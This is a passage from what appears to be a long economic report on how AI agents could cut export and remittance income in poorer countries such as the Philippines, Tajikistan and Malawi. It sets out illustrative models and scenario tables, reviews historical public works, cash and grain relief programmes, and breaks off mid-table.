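Agents can help exporters achieve some of this growth by lowering their costs, which lets them sell more abroad. A local accounting firm can also cut its costs, but it has no foreign customers to win. Montes-Rojas and colleagues reached a more hopeful result for Latin America partly because only exporters use AI in their model.

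### Who keeps the saving

The damage depends on what the AI supplier charges. In Levy Yeyati's model, buyer and supplier split the saving:

*price = supplier's cost + supplier's share × (cost of human work − supplier's cost)*

If a task costs $10 when a person does it and $1 when an AI agent does it, and the supplier keeps 30 percent of the $9 saving, the price is $3.70.

Using Brazil's national accounts, Levy Yeyati calculates how cheap agents must be for wider use to raise the country's production, measured at constant prices and after subtracting payments abroad. The agent's price must be below about 66 percent of the cost of human work in exports ($6.60 in this example) and about 15 percent in local services ($1.50). Wider use therefore reduces production if the supplier keeps more than about 15 percent of the saving in local services, or about 66 percent in exports, however low its own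 costs are. For Mexico, the thresholds are about 17 percent in local services and 45 percent in exports.

A local firm would buy the agent at $5 because it saves half the cost. The firm does not count the wages its former staff lose, or the sales that other businesses lose when those staff spend less.

Consumption can rise even while income falls, because agents make local services cheaper. Suppose local services in the example become 25 percent cheaper and other prices stay the same. The cost of living falls by about 11 percent, more than the 9 percent fall in income, so residents can buy about 2 percent more overall. But they buy more accounting and fewer exportable goods, a group that includes food, fuel and medicines. They spend 9 percent less on these goods and, with world prices unchanged, get 9 percent less of them. Real families would cut other things before food, which the model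 does not allow for, but a dismissed bookkeeper may have little else to cut.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that wages have already fallen to the lowest level people will accept, so workers whom agents replace may find no other job. If wages could fall further and everyone found work, cheaper agents would raise production, although workers might earn less. It also rules out foreign loans that could cover a temporary gap. The national accounts date from 2014, before generative AI, and Levy Yeyati has no data on how much work firms have delegated or how suppliers split the savings. The thresholds are useful for comparing local services with exports, but they do not show that Brazil is losing income now.

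Competition between AI companies has so far passed much of the saving on to buyers. Stanford's AI Index, which Levy Yeyati cites, reports that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. AI agents use many more tokens than simple chatbots, so the cost of a finished task may have fallen less.

Prices could rise again once a country has lost the skills to do the work itself. If a shortage of trained bookkeepers doubled the cost of human work, a supplier with the same 30 percent share could raise its price from $3.70 to $6.70. A rival offering the service for $4 would prevent most of that increase if customers could switch easily.

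### Cheap labour and moving capital

Levy Yeyati takes the price of a country's exports as given. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explain why AI could push it down. In their model, a poor country exports goods made almost entirely with labour, and rich countries combine them with capital, which includes skills as well as machines:

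*world output Y = Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ*

*K* is the world's capital, *L* its labour and *α* the share of income that goes to capital. The poor country's terms of trade, or what it can buy with a unit of its labour, are

*terms of trade = (1 − α) × Y ÷ L*

When machines take over some of the work, *α* rises. World output grows, but labour gets a smaller share of it. With three units of capital for each unit of labour, a rise in *α* from 0.4 to 0.5 would increase world output by 12 percent, but the poor country could buy 7 percent less with the same work. With eight units of capital, output would grow enough that the poor country could buy about 3 percent more.

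Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a country that exports textiles and imports food. If its people already live close to subsistence, worse terms of trade could push unskilled workers below it. An oil exporter that imports its food could face a similar loss if AI helped the world use less oil.

Workers may recover in the long run, because profitable new technology encourages firms to build more capital, which raises the demand for labour. In the simplest version of the model, workers end up better off. But if land or minerals are scarce, the owners of these resources may take the gains, leaving workers permanently worse off.

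*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) examines how better robots affect where investors put their money. It uses "robots" to mean AI and any other technology that replaces workers. Rich countries use more robots to begin with because their wages are higher, so they gain more when robots improve. Investors then move capital from poorer countries to richer ones, and GDP in the poorer countries falls for a time.

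The fall could become permanent if robots replace mainly unskilled workers. As the World Economic Forum's *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* (2020) explains, the goods that poorer countries specialise in would become cheaper, and investors would have less reason to build factories there. The result depends on the assumption that robots can easily replace workers. Alonso and colleagues found that firms use more robots where wages are higher, which supports this assumption but does not prove it.

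*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, rich Asian economies adopt AI early and grow faster, while poorer ones adopt it later and first have to pay more for capital. Higher borrowing costs could reduce what a country can import even if AI never affects its exports. For example, a government that refinances $10 billion of foreign debt at 8 percent instead of 6 needs another $200 million a year in foreign currency to pay the interest.

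### Robots and returning factories

Industrial robots offer a partial test of these theories because rich countries installed far more of them than poorer countries did. A company that had its products assembled abroad may move that work home if robots make it cheaper to do there, a change known as *reshoring*.

Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, studied local labour markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. He measured how much each place competed with American robots:

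*exposure = Σ (share of local workers in each export industry × competing American robots per Mexican export worker in that industry)*

He counted more robots as competitors in industries where the United States relied heavily on Mexican imports. To separate the effect of robots from other changes in American industry, he used the spread of robots in other countries to predict their spread in the United States.

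In a Mexican area with average exposure to American robots, the share of people with jobs grew by 0.43 percentage points less than it would have without them. This amounts to about 270,000 jobs across Mexico, and machine operators with little education lost the most. Exports and the number of export factories fell by similar proportions, which suggests that trade was the cause.

Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, studied a shorter period, 2004 to 2014. They also found that American robots slowed Mexico's export growth, but they found no effect on wage employment. One more robot per thousand American workers, about twice the actual increase, would have reduced the growth of exports per worker by 6.7 percent.

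The evidence from Colombia has changed since the first study, *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (Kugler, Kugler and colleagues, 2020), which estimated that American robots eliminated between 63,000 and 100,000 formal jobs there from 2011 to 2016. Colombia had only 124 industrial robots in 2016, so its own robots could hardly explain the losses. Places with more informal work lost fewer formal jobs. But the estimate implies that each new American robot eliminated about one job in Colombia alone, which seems high.

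Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo (2025), in *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries*, followed 2.9 million Colombian workers from 2009 to 2016 and found no clear fall in the number of years they had formal earnings. Workers in industries highly exposed to US robots earned about 1.4 percent less over the period than those in industries with little exposure, and those who moved to another industry or region lost the most. Colombia's exports to the United States also fell. The harm therefore seems to have come mainly through lower pay, and it was much smaller than large job losses would have caused.

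Robots can also increase trade, because a factory that produces more needs more parts. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018), in *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, found that when an industry in a rich country used 10 percent more robots, it imported 6.1 percent more from poorer countries, mostly parts and components. Its exports to those countries grew by 11.8 percent. If trade in the industry had been balanced at $100 million each way, the poorer countries would earn $6.1 million more but spend $11.8 million more, so they would have more export work but less foreign currency left over. Faber notes that the increase in imports from poorer countries disappears when the analysis covers only the United States, which may explain why the studies of Mexico and Colombia are more pessimistic.

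Baur, Flach and colleagues (2023) help to reconcile these findings in *North-South Trade*. They found that Latin American firms exported less when robots spread in their own industry abroad, but more when robots spread in industries that bought their products. For example, a Mexican factory that assembles car parts may lose orders, while another that supplies cable to the first factory's American competitor gains them. Overall, the gains were probably larger than the losses. Baur and colleagues also describe a study of Spanish firms that found no clear effect of robots on the value of imports from developing countries.

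Some reshoring has also failed. Faber mentions two highly automated Adidas shoe factories in Germany and the United States that needed far fewer workers than a typical factory in Asia. Adidas announced in 2019 that it would close both and use some of their technology at its Asian suppliers.

AI agents may create less new demand than robots in the countries that lose work. A carmaker that uses robots still buys cables and seats, but a company that uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions buys nothing from a call centre in Manila. The agent needs chips, electricity and minerals, which often come from other countries.

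### Cheaper trade and new exports

AI could also make international trade cheaper. Suppose paperwork, translation and planning make up a tenth of the cost of importing grain, and AI cuts those costs by a third. If importers pass on the saving, the grain becomes about 3 percent cheaper for everyone, including people who have never used AI.

The World Trade Organization projected in 2025 that AI could make world trade 34 to 37 percent larger by 2040 than it would be without AI. World GDP could be 12 to 13 percent higher, according to Reuters' *AI set to transform global trade, says World Trade Organization report* (2025). If low- and middle-income economies halved the gap between their digital infrastructure and that of rich countries, their incomes could rise by about 15 percent and 14 percent respectively (Textalks, *AI could boost global trade by 40%*).

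Such gains would be very valuable, but they depend on investment in networks and skills that many governments may not be able to afford. They would also come slowly. An income gain of 14 percent over 15 years is less than 1 percent a year, while a client can end a contract within months. A country could reach the WTO's projection for 2040 and still struggle to pay for imports for several years before then.

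Some countries already earn money from building AI. World trade in goods was 4.9 percent higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, partly because of demand for AI equipment and partly because importers bought goods early, according to the WTO's *AI goods and frontloading lift world trade in 2025*. The World Bank finds that AI-related exports are growing in low- and middle-income countries, but that only a few firms capture much of the value.

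*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) describes how Madagascar supplies raw materials to Japan and South Korea, while its workers prepare data for French AI companies. Data workers label recordings, check answers and do other tasks that AI systems need, and most have little job security or social protection. Tubaro cites a business forecast that the market for data work will grow from $3.8 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2030. Even the 2030 figure is less than half of the Philippine outsourcing industry's 2025 revenue.

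Mineral exporters could benefit for longer. World demand for minerals may double by 2040, and AI adds to it, but much of the increase comes from the shift to cleaner energy. Mines can bring in foreign currency and taxes without employing many people, as happened in Chile when copper replaced nitrate. A country that exports unprocessed minerals also gets only a small part of the price of a finished chip.

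### Higher prices for phones and energy

Countries that export neither minerals nor electronics still have to pay for them. AI data centres have bought so much memory that phone makers face shortages and higher costs, and are supplying fewer of the phones under $200 that poorer families are most likely to buy.

Many people need a phone to receive money from relatives, find casual work or get farming advice. Expensive phones do not directly cause hunger, and families can keep using old ones or buy them second-hand. But people who delay buying a phone will also wait longer for some of the benefits of AI.

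Energy prices affect food more directly. Data centres use about 20 percent of Ireland's metered electricity and 25 percent of Virginia's, according to Tubaro, and the World Bank's report includes a projection that their worldwide use will double by 2030. If American power stations burn more natural gas to supply data centres, less may be left to ship abroad, and importing countries such as Bangladesh may pay more for it. Gas is also the main raw material for nitrogen fertiliser, so farmers could face higher costs a season later.

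The size of this effect is unclear, and the 2026 war with Iran makes it harder to isolate. New power stations and more efficient chips could reduce the effect. Even a modest increase in fuel prices would matter to a country already short of dollars. If its fuel imports cost $4 billion a year, a 5 percent price rise would add $200 million.

### What governments lose

Governments lose tax revenue when money that once paid local wages goes to foreign companies. Suppose a company pays its office staff $10 million a year. With a 10 percent income tax and a 15 percent value-added tax (VAT) on what the staff buy, the government collects about $2.2 million. The company then replaces the staff with foreign AI agents for $7 million a year and keeps the other $3 million as profit. With a 25 percent profit tax, and VAT on what the owners spend at home, the government collects about $1 million. It collects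 less if the owners live abroad, or if competition forces the company to pass its savings on to customers.

The loss is especially serious where most people work informally and pay no income tax. Montes-Rojas and colleagues warn that AI could shrink the tax base by pushing more people into such work. At the same time, more people may need public support. In *Burning the Bridge*, the government uses VAT to fill the gap:

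*VAT rate = (grants to everyone + support for people without work − taxes on wages and agents) ÷ domestic spending*

In another invented example, a government pays $20 billion in grants and $5 billion in support for people without work, and collects $5 billion in wage taxes. With domestic spending of $200 billion, it needs a VAT rate of 10 percent to cover the remaining $20 billion. If domestic spending falls by 9 percent, support rises to $9 billion, and wage taxes fall to $4 billion, the rate has to rise to almost 14 percent. VAT also makes food more expensive for the people the grants are meant to help, unless the government exempts food.

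Governments could tax payments to foreign AI suppliers. In the example with wages of $10 and a supplier's cost of $1, a supplier that keeps 66 percent of the saving charges $6.94. With a 15 percent tax, the buyer in Levy Yeyati's model pays 5 cents more and the supplier receives 86 cents less. The tax therefore falls mostly on foreign profits when the supplier has a lot of bargaining power. Where competition has pushed the price down to the supplier's cost, the buyer pays the whole tax. The buyer would probably also pay it if a large AI company charged the same price everywhere and refused to negotiate with a small country.

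Other taxes also have gaps. Countries can charge VAT on a family's subscription to a foreign chatbot, but businesses can usually reclaim the VAT they pay. A tax on company profits may miss an AI supplier that sells online and has no office in the country. Korinek and Stiglitz propose a minimum tax on capital and global rules that would let countries tax digital transactions within their borders. Countries that act alone risk retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

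A government could also buy shares in the companies that profit from AI. In one scenario in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), foreigners initially own 60 percent of the shares in a country's companies. A 30 percent income tax gives the government enough money to buy most of the new shares, so the foreign stake gradually shrinks. Profits still leave the country in the meantime, which reduces tax revenue. A government that needs its revenue for clinics and food would have little left to invest. Shares in local firms also would not give it a claim on the profits of a foreign AI supplier.

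More tax revenue in local currency does not by itself help a country pay for imports. If a government taxes its own residents and gives the money to dismissed workers, more people can afford food, but the central bank has no more dollars than before. A tax does save dollars if it makes a foreign supplier accept a lower price. In the example above, $6.08 would go abroad for each task instead of $6.94.

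## How large a loss would it take?

The same percentage loss would affect the Philippines, Tajikistan and Malawi very differently. The Philippines sells office work abroad and receives money from migrants, while Tajikistan depends mainly on wages earned in Russia. Malawi has relatively few jobs that AI can do, but it is so short of foreign exchange that even a small loss would be hard to absorb.

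### Three national accounts

The Malawian figures below are mostly estimates for 2024 from the IMF's *Malawi 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). Those for the Philippines and Tajikistan are rough approximations for the same year, not official statistics. They are good enough to compare the countries, but a government planning its reserves would need exact figures.

| Billions of dollars | Philippines | Tajikistan | Malawi |
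|---|---|---|---|
| Goods exports | 55 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Services exports | 52 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Remittances | 38 | 6.8 | 0.45 at most |
| Aid grants | under 1 | under 0.5 | 1.01 |
| Food imports | 19 | 1 | no separate figure |
| Fuel imports | 18 | 0.8 | 0.49, plus 0.25 for fertiliser |
| Foreign debt service | 17 | under 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Official reserves | 106 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Months of imports those reserves would cover | 7.5 | 6 | 0.4 |

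Malawi's figure for remittances is the IMF's total for private transfers, which may include money from foreign charities. The World Bank says Malawi's remittances have "turned negative", which would mean more money leaves than arrives.

Malawi receives more in grants than it earns from all its goods exports, 57 percent of which are tobacco. CDH Investment Bank's *Economic review* (2026) puts the country's official and private foreign currency reserves at a combined $609 million at the end of 2025, or 2.4 months of imports. The government cannot freely spend the private reserves, which belong to banks and companies.

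### The yearly gap

The three scenarios here are illustrations, not forecasts. Each combines a fall in services exports with a fall in remittances and leaves everything else in the account unchanged. The figures in brackets give the yearly loss as a percentage of the country's food import bill or, for Malawi, of its fuel and fertiliser bill.

| Scenario | Services exports | Remittances | Philippines | Tajikistan | Malawi |
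|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | down 10% | down 10% | $9.0 billion (47%) | $0.7 billion (70%) | $94 million (13%) |
| Medium | down 30% | down 20% | $23.2 billion (122%) | $1.4 billion (140%) | $235 million (32%) |
| Large | down 50% | down 40% | $41.2 billion (217%) | $2.8 billion (280%) | $422 million (57%) |

The Philippines could still import food even if the gap were larger than its food bill, because it could buy fewer cars and machines first. The medium loss equals about 14 percent of the country's total imports. The country might also lose less than the table shows, because foreign owners already take some of the outsourcing industry's revenue. If only three-quarters of the lost services income would have stayed in the country, the medium gap would be $19.3 billion.

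The large scenario is extreme for the Philippines, whose services exports include tourism and transport, which AI agents cannot easily replace. If all the losses fell on the outsourcing industry, which took in $40 billion in 2025, it would have to lose about 65 percent of its revenue. The medium scenario would require a loss of 39 percent. Price cuts of 25 to 30 percent, like those that clients of Indian companies are demanding, would not cause even the medium scenario unless the volume of work also fell.

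Nearly all of Tajikistan's loss comes from remittances. A 40 percent fall would be only somewhat larger than the fall of about a third in 2015, but remittances recovered after that, and the scenarios assume that they do not.

AI would add to Malawi's existing shortage of foreign currency, but other risks are larger. A 10 percent cut in grants would cost $101 million a year, more than the total loss in the small scenario. In 2025 the IMF projected that foreign debt payments due that year would jump to $980 million, or 64 percent of export earnings, unless creditors agreed to change the terms.

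### How long reserves would last

Suppose the loss builds up steadily over *T* years to a yearly gap *G* and then stays there. If the central bank covers the whole gap from reserves *R*, they last

*T ÷ 2 + R ÷ G years*

as long as the answer is at least *T*. If it is less, the reserves run out while the loss is still growing, after √(2 × T × R ÷ G) years.

| Years until reserves run out | Loss builds over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 10 years |
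|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, small loss | 12.3 | 13.3 | 16.8 |
| Philippines, medium loss | 5.1 | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| Philippines, large loss | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Tajikistan, small loss | 6.2 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
| Tajikistan, medium loss | 3.3 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Tajikistan, large loss | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Malawi, small loss | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Malawi, medium loss | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Malawi, large loss | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

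These times are much longer than the months of imports in the first table because reserves only have to cover the missing income. They are also overstated, since no central bank can safely spend all its reserves. A common rule of thumb is to keep enough for three months of imports. If the Philippines did so, its reserves would cover a large, one-year loss for about two years instead of three. Tajikistan's would last a little over one year instead of two.

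Malawi is already far below three months of import cover, so in practice it has no reserves to spend. The World Bank (2026) reported in February that a dollar cost over 140 percent more on the parallel market than at the official rate. At an official rate of about 1,750 kwacha, an importer who could not get dollars from a bank might have to pay more than 4,200 kwacha for each one. A further loss of income would probably soon leave fuel stations empty and widen the gap between the two rates.

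### What happens to one household

In this example, the Philippines suffers the medium loss and does not use its reserves. If imports fall by half a percent for each 1 percent rise in the price of a dollar, that price has to rise about 27 percent to cut imports by 14 percent. The real response could be weaker or stronger, and it would probably grow over time.

Suppose the labourer from the first example lives in the Philippines, buys rice and has a brother working abroad. Her household still needs 50 kilograms of rice a month. The prices of rice and her other essentials rise by just 15 percent, because only part of their cost depends on the dollar. Her daily wage stays at 5 units, but her employer cuts her working days by a fifth because his customers have less to spend.

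| Each change adds to those above it | Days worked | Brother's money | Rice price | Other needs | Rice she can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 30 | 90 kg |
| Brother sends 20% less | 20 | 16 | 1.00 | 30 | 86 kg |
| Dollar and prices rise | 20 | 20.3 | 1.15 | 34.5 | 75 kg |
| Work falls by a fifth | 16 | 20.3 | 1.15 | 34.5 | 57 kg |
| Brother loses his job | 16 | 0 | 1.15 | 34.5 | 40 kg |

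The weaker currency makes up for the cut in her brother's transfer, since each dollar he sends converts into more local money. But prices have risen, so she can buy less rice. She can still feed the household on 16 days' work, but not on 14.

The last row matters most. A 20 percent fall in a country's remittances could mean that every migrant sends a fifth less or that one in five sends nothing, and the central bank would record the same loss either way. This household gets by in the first case but may fall well below its minimum in the second.

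The losses would also differ between men and women. Murugan and colleagues calculate an AI exposure score of 0.296 for working women in the Philippines and 0.221 for men, mainly because more women do office and sales work. A family that relies on a daughter's call-centre salary could therefore be at greater risk than the national average.

Many families in Malawi would have no such margin, so any further loss is too large for them. The National Statistical Office's *Consumer Price Index July 2026* (2026) reports that prices were 20.8 percent higher than a year earlier. A labourer whose wage had not changed could therefore buy 17 percent less. According to the World Bank, nearly half the population already cannot afford a basic set of goods.

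### What could fill the gap

Cheaper imports would help all three countries. If AI cut trade costs enough to make imports 3 percent cheaper, the Philippines would save about $5 billion a year, or 22 percent of its medium gap. Malawi would save $126 million, more than half of its medium gap, because it imports about three times as much as it exports. For the same reason, a rise of less than 6 percent in import prices would cost Malawi as much as the medium loss.

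New exports could cover the rest. After the saving on imports, goods exports would have to grow as follows to close the medium gap:

| Growth in goods exports needed | If it must happen in 1 year | Per year over 3 years | Per year over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 33% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Tajikistan | 63% | 18% | 5.0% |
| Malawi | 11% | 3.7% | 1.1% |

A country could plausibly achieve the growth in the last column. The growth in the first column would be extraordinary for the Philippines or Tajikistan, since companies need time to build factories and find customers. The speed of the loss therefore matters more for new exports than for reserves. If a loss is spread over ten years instead of one, reserves last at most four and a half years longer, but the country has nine more years to find other income.

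The table still understates how much exports would have to grow, because factories that assemble electronics import many of their parts. If imported parts make up two-fifths of the export price, Philippine exports would have to grow by 55 percent, not 33.

Some countries can gain from selling AI equipment. The World Bank reports that goods used to build or run AI rose from about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 percent by the end of 2025, and that low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these exports. China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand sold the most. Tajikistan and Malawi have much less of the industry needed to produce such goods.

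Malawi also cannot simply sell more tobacco, its main export. CDH Investment Bank put the 2026 crop at 197 million kilograms, while buyers wanted 170 million.

### When very capable AI might arrive

Some researchers expect AI to match people at most mental tasks within a few years, while others think this won't happen until the middle of the century or later.

Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because an AI could match an ordinary worker long before it surpassed the best professionals in every field. The easier milestone matters more for an exporter of routine office work, because clients could replace a call centre with AI that can't yet outperform the best lawyers.

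The date such an AI arrives mostly determines how long a country has to prepare. The speed of the losses after that depends on how quickly clients and employers adopt it. An AI that arrived in 2028 could take ten years to spread through cautious companies, while one that arrived in 2050 could spread within a year or two if companies had already reorganised around earlier systems.

The World Bank's scenarios to 2035 separate what AI can do from how much people use it. In the moderate scenario, 2.5 percent of the occupations that AI does not yet affect become exposed each year, so that about 25 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries would be exposed by 2035. In the advanced scenario, 10 percent become exposed each year, including much manual work, and more than half of jobs would be exposed by 2035. If those countries also move towards the mix of jobs found in rich countries, the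 moderate estimate rises to just above 30 percent.

The World Bank measures adoption by the share of people who use ChatGPT. If AI spreads as the internet did, use in poorer countries grows more than tenfold in a decade, but the gap with rich countries still widens from 24 to 46 percentage points. If poorer countries are instead on course to catch up with rich ones by 2055, their use grows almost twentyfold by 2035. The World Bank concludes that adoption matters more than technical progress, which raises exposure only about fourfold even in the advanced scenario.

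That comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI use starts from a very low level and can multiply many times. It also measures adoption only within the poorer countries. A call centre in Manila can lose its contract when an American bank adopts AI, even if nobody in the Philippines does. Slow adoption at home would protect some local clerks' jobs, but not export earnings.

The World Bank considers the widening-gap scenario the most likely. It may also be the most harmful for exporters of office work, because foreign clients would replace their services with AI before firms at home saw much benefit from it.

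### If many countries lose income together

The calculations so far treat each country in isolation, but if AI replaced call-centre work, India and the Philippines would both lose it. A medium loss across the Indian technology industry, the Philippine outsourcing industry and all remittances to low- and middle-income countries would total about $237 billion a year, including about $146 billion in remittances.

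New exports would be harder to sell if many countries tried to sell them at once. The Philippines might be able to sell a third more goods at current prices. But if competing countries also expanded and prices fell by 15 percent, the same increase in volume would raise earnings by only 13 percent. The Philippines would then need to sell 56 percent more goods to close its medium gap.

Cheaper currencies would also help less. If competing countries' currencies all fell by the same amount, no country would gain an advantage over the others, but each would still pay more of its own currency for a dollar's worth of wheat or oil.

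Countries can normally share risks because they have bad years at different times. Suppose *n* countries pool their reserves, each faces losses that typically vary by *σ* from year to year, and *ρ* measures how closely those losses move together. The average loss in the group then typically varies by

*σ × √(1 ÷ n + (1 − 1 ÷ n) × ρ)*

If ten countries share their losses equally and those losses are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0), the standard deviation of each country's loss falls from *σ* to about 0.32*σ*, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. If the correlation is 0.8, the reduction is less than a tenth. Even a perfect pool could not replace income that all its members had lost permanently.

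Countries would also be asking the same lenders for help at the same time. Malawi already struggles to get a loan when it applies alone. allAfrica's *Malawi* (2026) reports that two weeks of talks with the IMF ended in October without an agreement, although the IMF praised the government's reforms.

A loss shared by many countries could lower some import prices if those countries bought less fuel and food. If both became 10 percent cheaper, the Philippines would save $3.7 billion a year, about a sixth of its medium gap. Prices might not fall that far, because people cut back on food last and poorer countries use only part of the world's oil. If AI raised energy prices instead, the Philippines would pay more for fuel.

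## Public works, cash transfers and grain stocks

A government can help people who have lost their earnings by hiring them, giving them money or selling grain to bring down its price. In the earlier example, the farm labourer's work halved while the price of grain doubled to 2 units a kilogram. With 50 units in wages and 20 from her brother, she could buy 35 of the 50 kilograms her household needed. She could buy the full amount if she worked ten days on a public works scheme at 3 units a day, received a grant of 30 units, or if the government sold enough grain to lower the price to 1.4. If she also needed 30 units for rent, fuel and medicine, the grant would have to be 60.

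### How each one works

Public works usually pay low wages, so people with better work stay away and officials do not have to investigate everyone's income. India's Famine Commission recommended this approach in 1880, with separate relief for people who could not work. Officials can often identify these people easily. *Hunger and Public Action* (Dreze and Sen, 1989) lists the 26 people who received such relief in three villages in Gujarat during the drought of 1987. Most were elderly, widowed or disabled, and only one case looked doubtful.

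A worker who gives up other earnings to join a public works scheme gains less than her full wage. If she earns 3 units a day on road work but loses odd jobs worth 1, she gains only 2. Ravallion notes that relief work is therefore most cost-effective when other employment has collapsed. But heavy labour makes people hungrier, and those who are already starving cannot do it, so the work has to start early.

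Cash is quicker to deliver than grain and lets a family decide what it needs most. But officials have to decide who gets it, and they can leave out people in need.

Public grain helps anyone who buys food, including people missing from the government's lists, but much of the benefit goes to families who could have paid the full price. It can also discourage hoarding, since traders have less reason to hold grain back if they expect the government to sell more. India's grain output per person fell by about 13 percent in the drought of 1987–88, but cereal prices rose by only about 7 percent. The government began 1987 with 23.6 million tonnes in store and let the stock fall to 10 million. Ravallion warns that sales from a nearly empty store can encourage hoarding, because traders expect a shortage once it runs out.

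### When cash does not buy enough food

Cash helps only if there is food to buy. Imagine a village of 1,000 families with 40,000 kilograms of grain for sale. Half are labourers' families with 70 units of money each to spend on grain, and the rest have 90 each. The government then gives every labourer's family 30 more.

| | Before the grants | Grants, but the road is closed | Grants, and traders bring grain at the old price |
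|---|---|---|---|
| Price per kilogram | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| Each labourer's family buys | 35 kg | 42 kg | 50 kg |
| Each other family buys | 45 kg | 38 kg | 45 kg |
| Grain sold | 40,000 kg | 40,000 kg | 47,500 kg |

With the road closed, the labourers can eat more only if the other families eat less. The village has just 40 kilograms per family, so no amount of cash could give everyone 50. A siege, a flood, a ban on moving grain or a national shortage of foreign exchange can cause this problem.

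Cash grants can raise food prices, but Dreze and Sen still prefer them to waiting for food aid, because richer families can usually cut back more safely than poor ones. They warn that poor people who receive no grant then face the higher prices without help. Cash should work well in a town where office workers have lost their jobs but the shops are full and the roads are open.

### Maharashtra and Botswana

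The Indian state of Maharashtra, with about 50 million people, had three years of drought from 1970 to 1973. In the last year it grew only 51 kilograms of cereals per person, less than a third of what Indians normally ate. The state hired nearly 5 million people at the peak and provided almost a billion days of work in a year. In most of the 70 badly affected villages that researchers surveyed, relief wages made up well over half of all income.

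Workers spent their wages on food, and traders brought in grain from neighbouring states to meet the demand. This trade was illegal, but officials ignored it. Dreze and Sen calculate that the state's grain consumption could have fallen by 40 percent if officials had enforced the ban.

There was very little sign of starvation deaths or higher mortality, but people ate less. In the ten drought-affected districts with survey data, cereal consumption per person was 16 percent lower in 1972–73 than in 1967–68. It fell by 18 percent among large farmers and 21 percent among farm labourers. Dreze and Sen call this distribution remarkably even, which is a fair description compared with most famines. Even so, the share of households eating less than 12 kilograms of cereals per person a month rose from 39 to 60 percent.

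In the drought of 1979–80, Botswana tried to deliver free food to its villages by lorry, but transport problems delayed the food and some people starved. When drought returned in 1982, the government left most of the food trade to shops and paid cash wages for public works. In 1985–86 it employed 74,000 people for about 40 days on average. Relief wages replaced almost a third of the rural income lost through crop failure between 1983 and 1985. About two-thirds of the population of just over a million also received free food.

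Botswana's harvest of food crops fell from 55,000 tonnes in 1981 to 7,000 in 1984. Yet Dreze and Sen found no significant evidence of starvation deaths, and child malnutrition rose only slightly and briefly. More people wanted relief work than the government could employ. Botswana could afford the relief programme because its diamond mines kept earning money, and it could import food freely from South Africa. A country whose main export had failed would have lacked the revenue to fund relief and the dollars to import food.

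Cape Verde's loss lasted much longer, with drought ruining its farming almost continuously from 1968 to 1986. After independence in 1975, the government sold donated food on the open market and used the proceeds to pay for public works, which employed 29 percent of the labour force in 1983. Estimated infant mortality fell from 105 deaths per 1,000 births in 1975 to 65 in 1986. Public works can therefore support people for a decade or more, but Cape Verde relied on foreign food aid and money from its many emigrants.

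### Rice in Bangladesh and Indonesia

In 1998 floods covered about two-thirds of Bangladesh and destroyed more than 2 million tons of rice. A few years earlier the government had allowed private traders to import rice, and after the floods they brought in more than 2 million tons, mostly from India. These imports were several times what the government distributed, and they kept the price close to the cost of Indian rice. The government also gave free grain to about 4 million poor families.

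Bangladesh avoided a repeat of the 1974 famine partly because importers could get dollars and India had rice to sell. Many families hit by the flooding still had to borrow to buy food, and some were in debt for more than a year.

Indonesia's 1998 crisis was more like a shock that starts with office jobs, because a financial collapse destroyed many urban jobs. The currency lost most of its value and food prices more than doubled. The government offered poor families 10 kilograms of rice a month, and later 20, at less than half the market price. In a national survey early in 1999, about half of the poorest fifth of households had bought some of this rice, but so had more than a third of other households. Village leaders often divided the rice equally to avoid quarrels, which left less for the neediest families.

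### Late wages and missed households

People without savings cannot wait long for their pay. Ethiopia's public works had helped prevent a large famine in 1982 and 1983, but in 1984 relief agencies diverted the food used to pay the workers to emergency feeding. Hundreds of thousands of people lost their jobs or kept working without pay, while the new feeding programmes had transport problems. Dreze and Sen suspect that expanding the existing works would have been more effective.

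Ethiopia started a permanent scheme, the Productive Safety Net Programme, in 2005. It has supported up to 8 million rural people at a time, mostly through seasonal public works that pay in food or cash, and has cost roughly $500 million a year. The economist Guush Berhane and colleagues estimated that families who took part for five years went short of food for 1.3 fewer months a year than families who took part for one year.

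In its early years the programme often paid people late. In 2008 its cash wage rose from 6 to 8 birr a day while grain prices in many places more than doubled, so a day's pay in those places bought over a third less grain. Payment in grain would have protected workers from the price rise, but it requires the government to transport and store the grain.

Togo's Novissi programme was much faster. The government launched it in April 2020, within weeks of the first pandemic restrictions, for informal workers who had lost income. People applied by mobile phone and received about $20 a month in mobile money. By March 2021 Novissi had paid about $24 million to about 820,000 people, roughly a tenth of the population. The average of about $30 each was enough to help a family through a short lockdown but not to replace a lost livelihood. Togo could act quickly because many people already used mobile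 money.

To extend the programme to poor rural areas, researchers used phone records and satellite images to predict who was poorest. They estimated that this method would miss 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than choosing recipients by area alone.

The method did much worse in Bangladesh. The World Bank describes a study of a cash programme there for the poorest 21 percent of 106,000 households. Researchers compared predictions from phone records with predictions from home visits to list each family's possessions.

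| Method | Share of poor households it selected |
|---|---|
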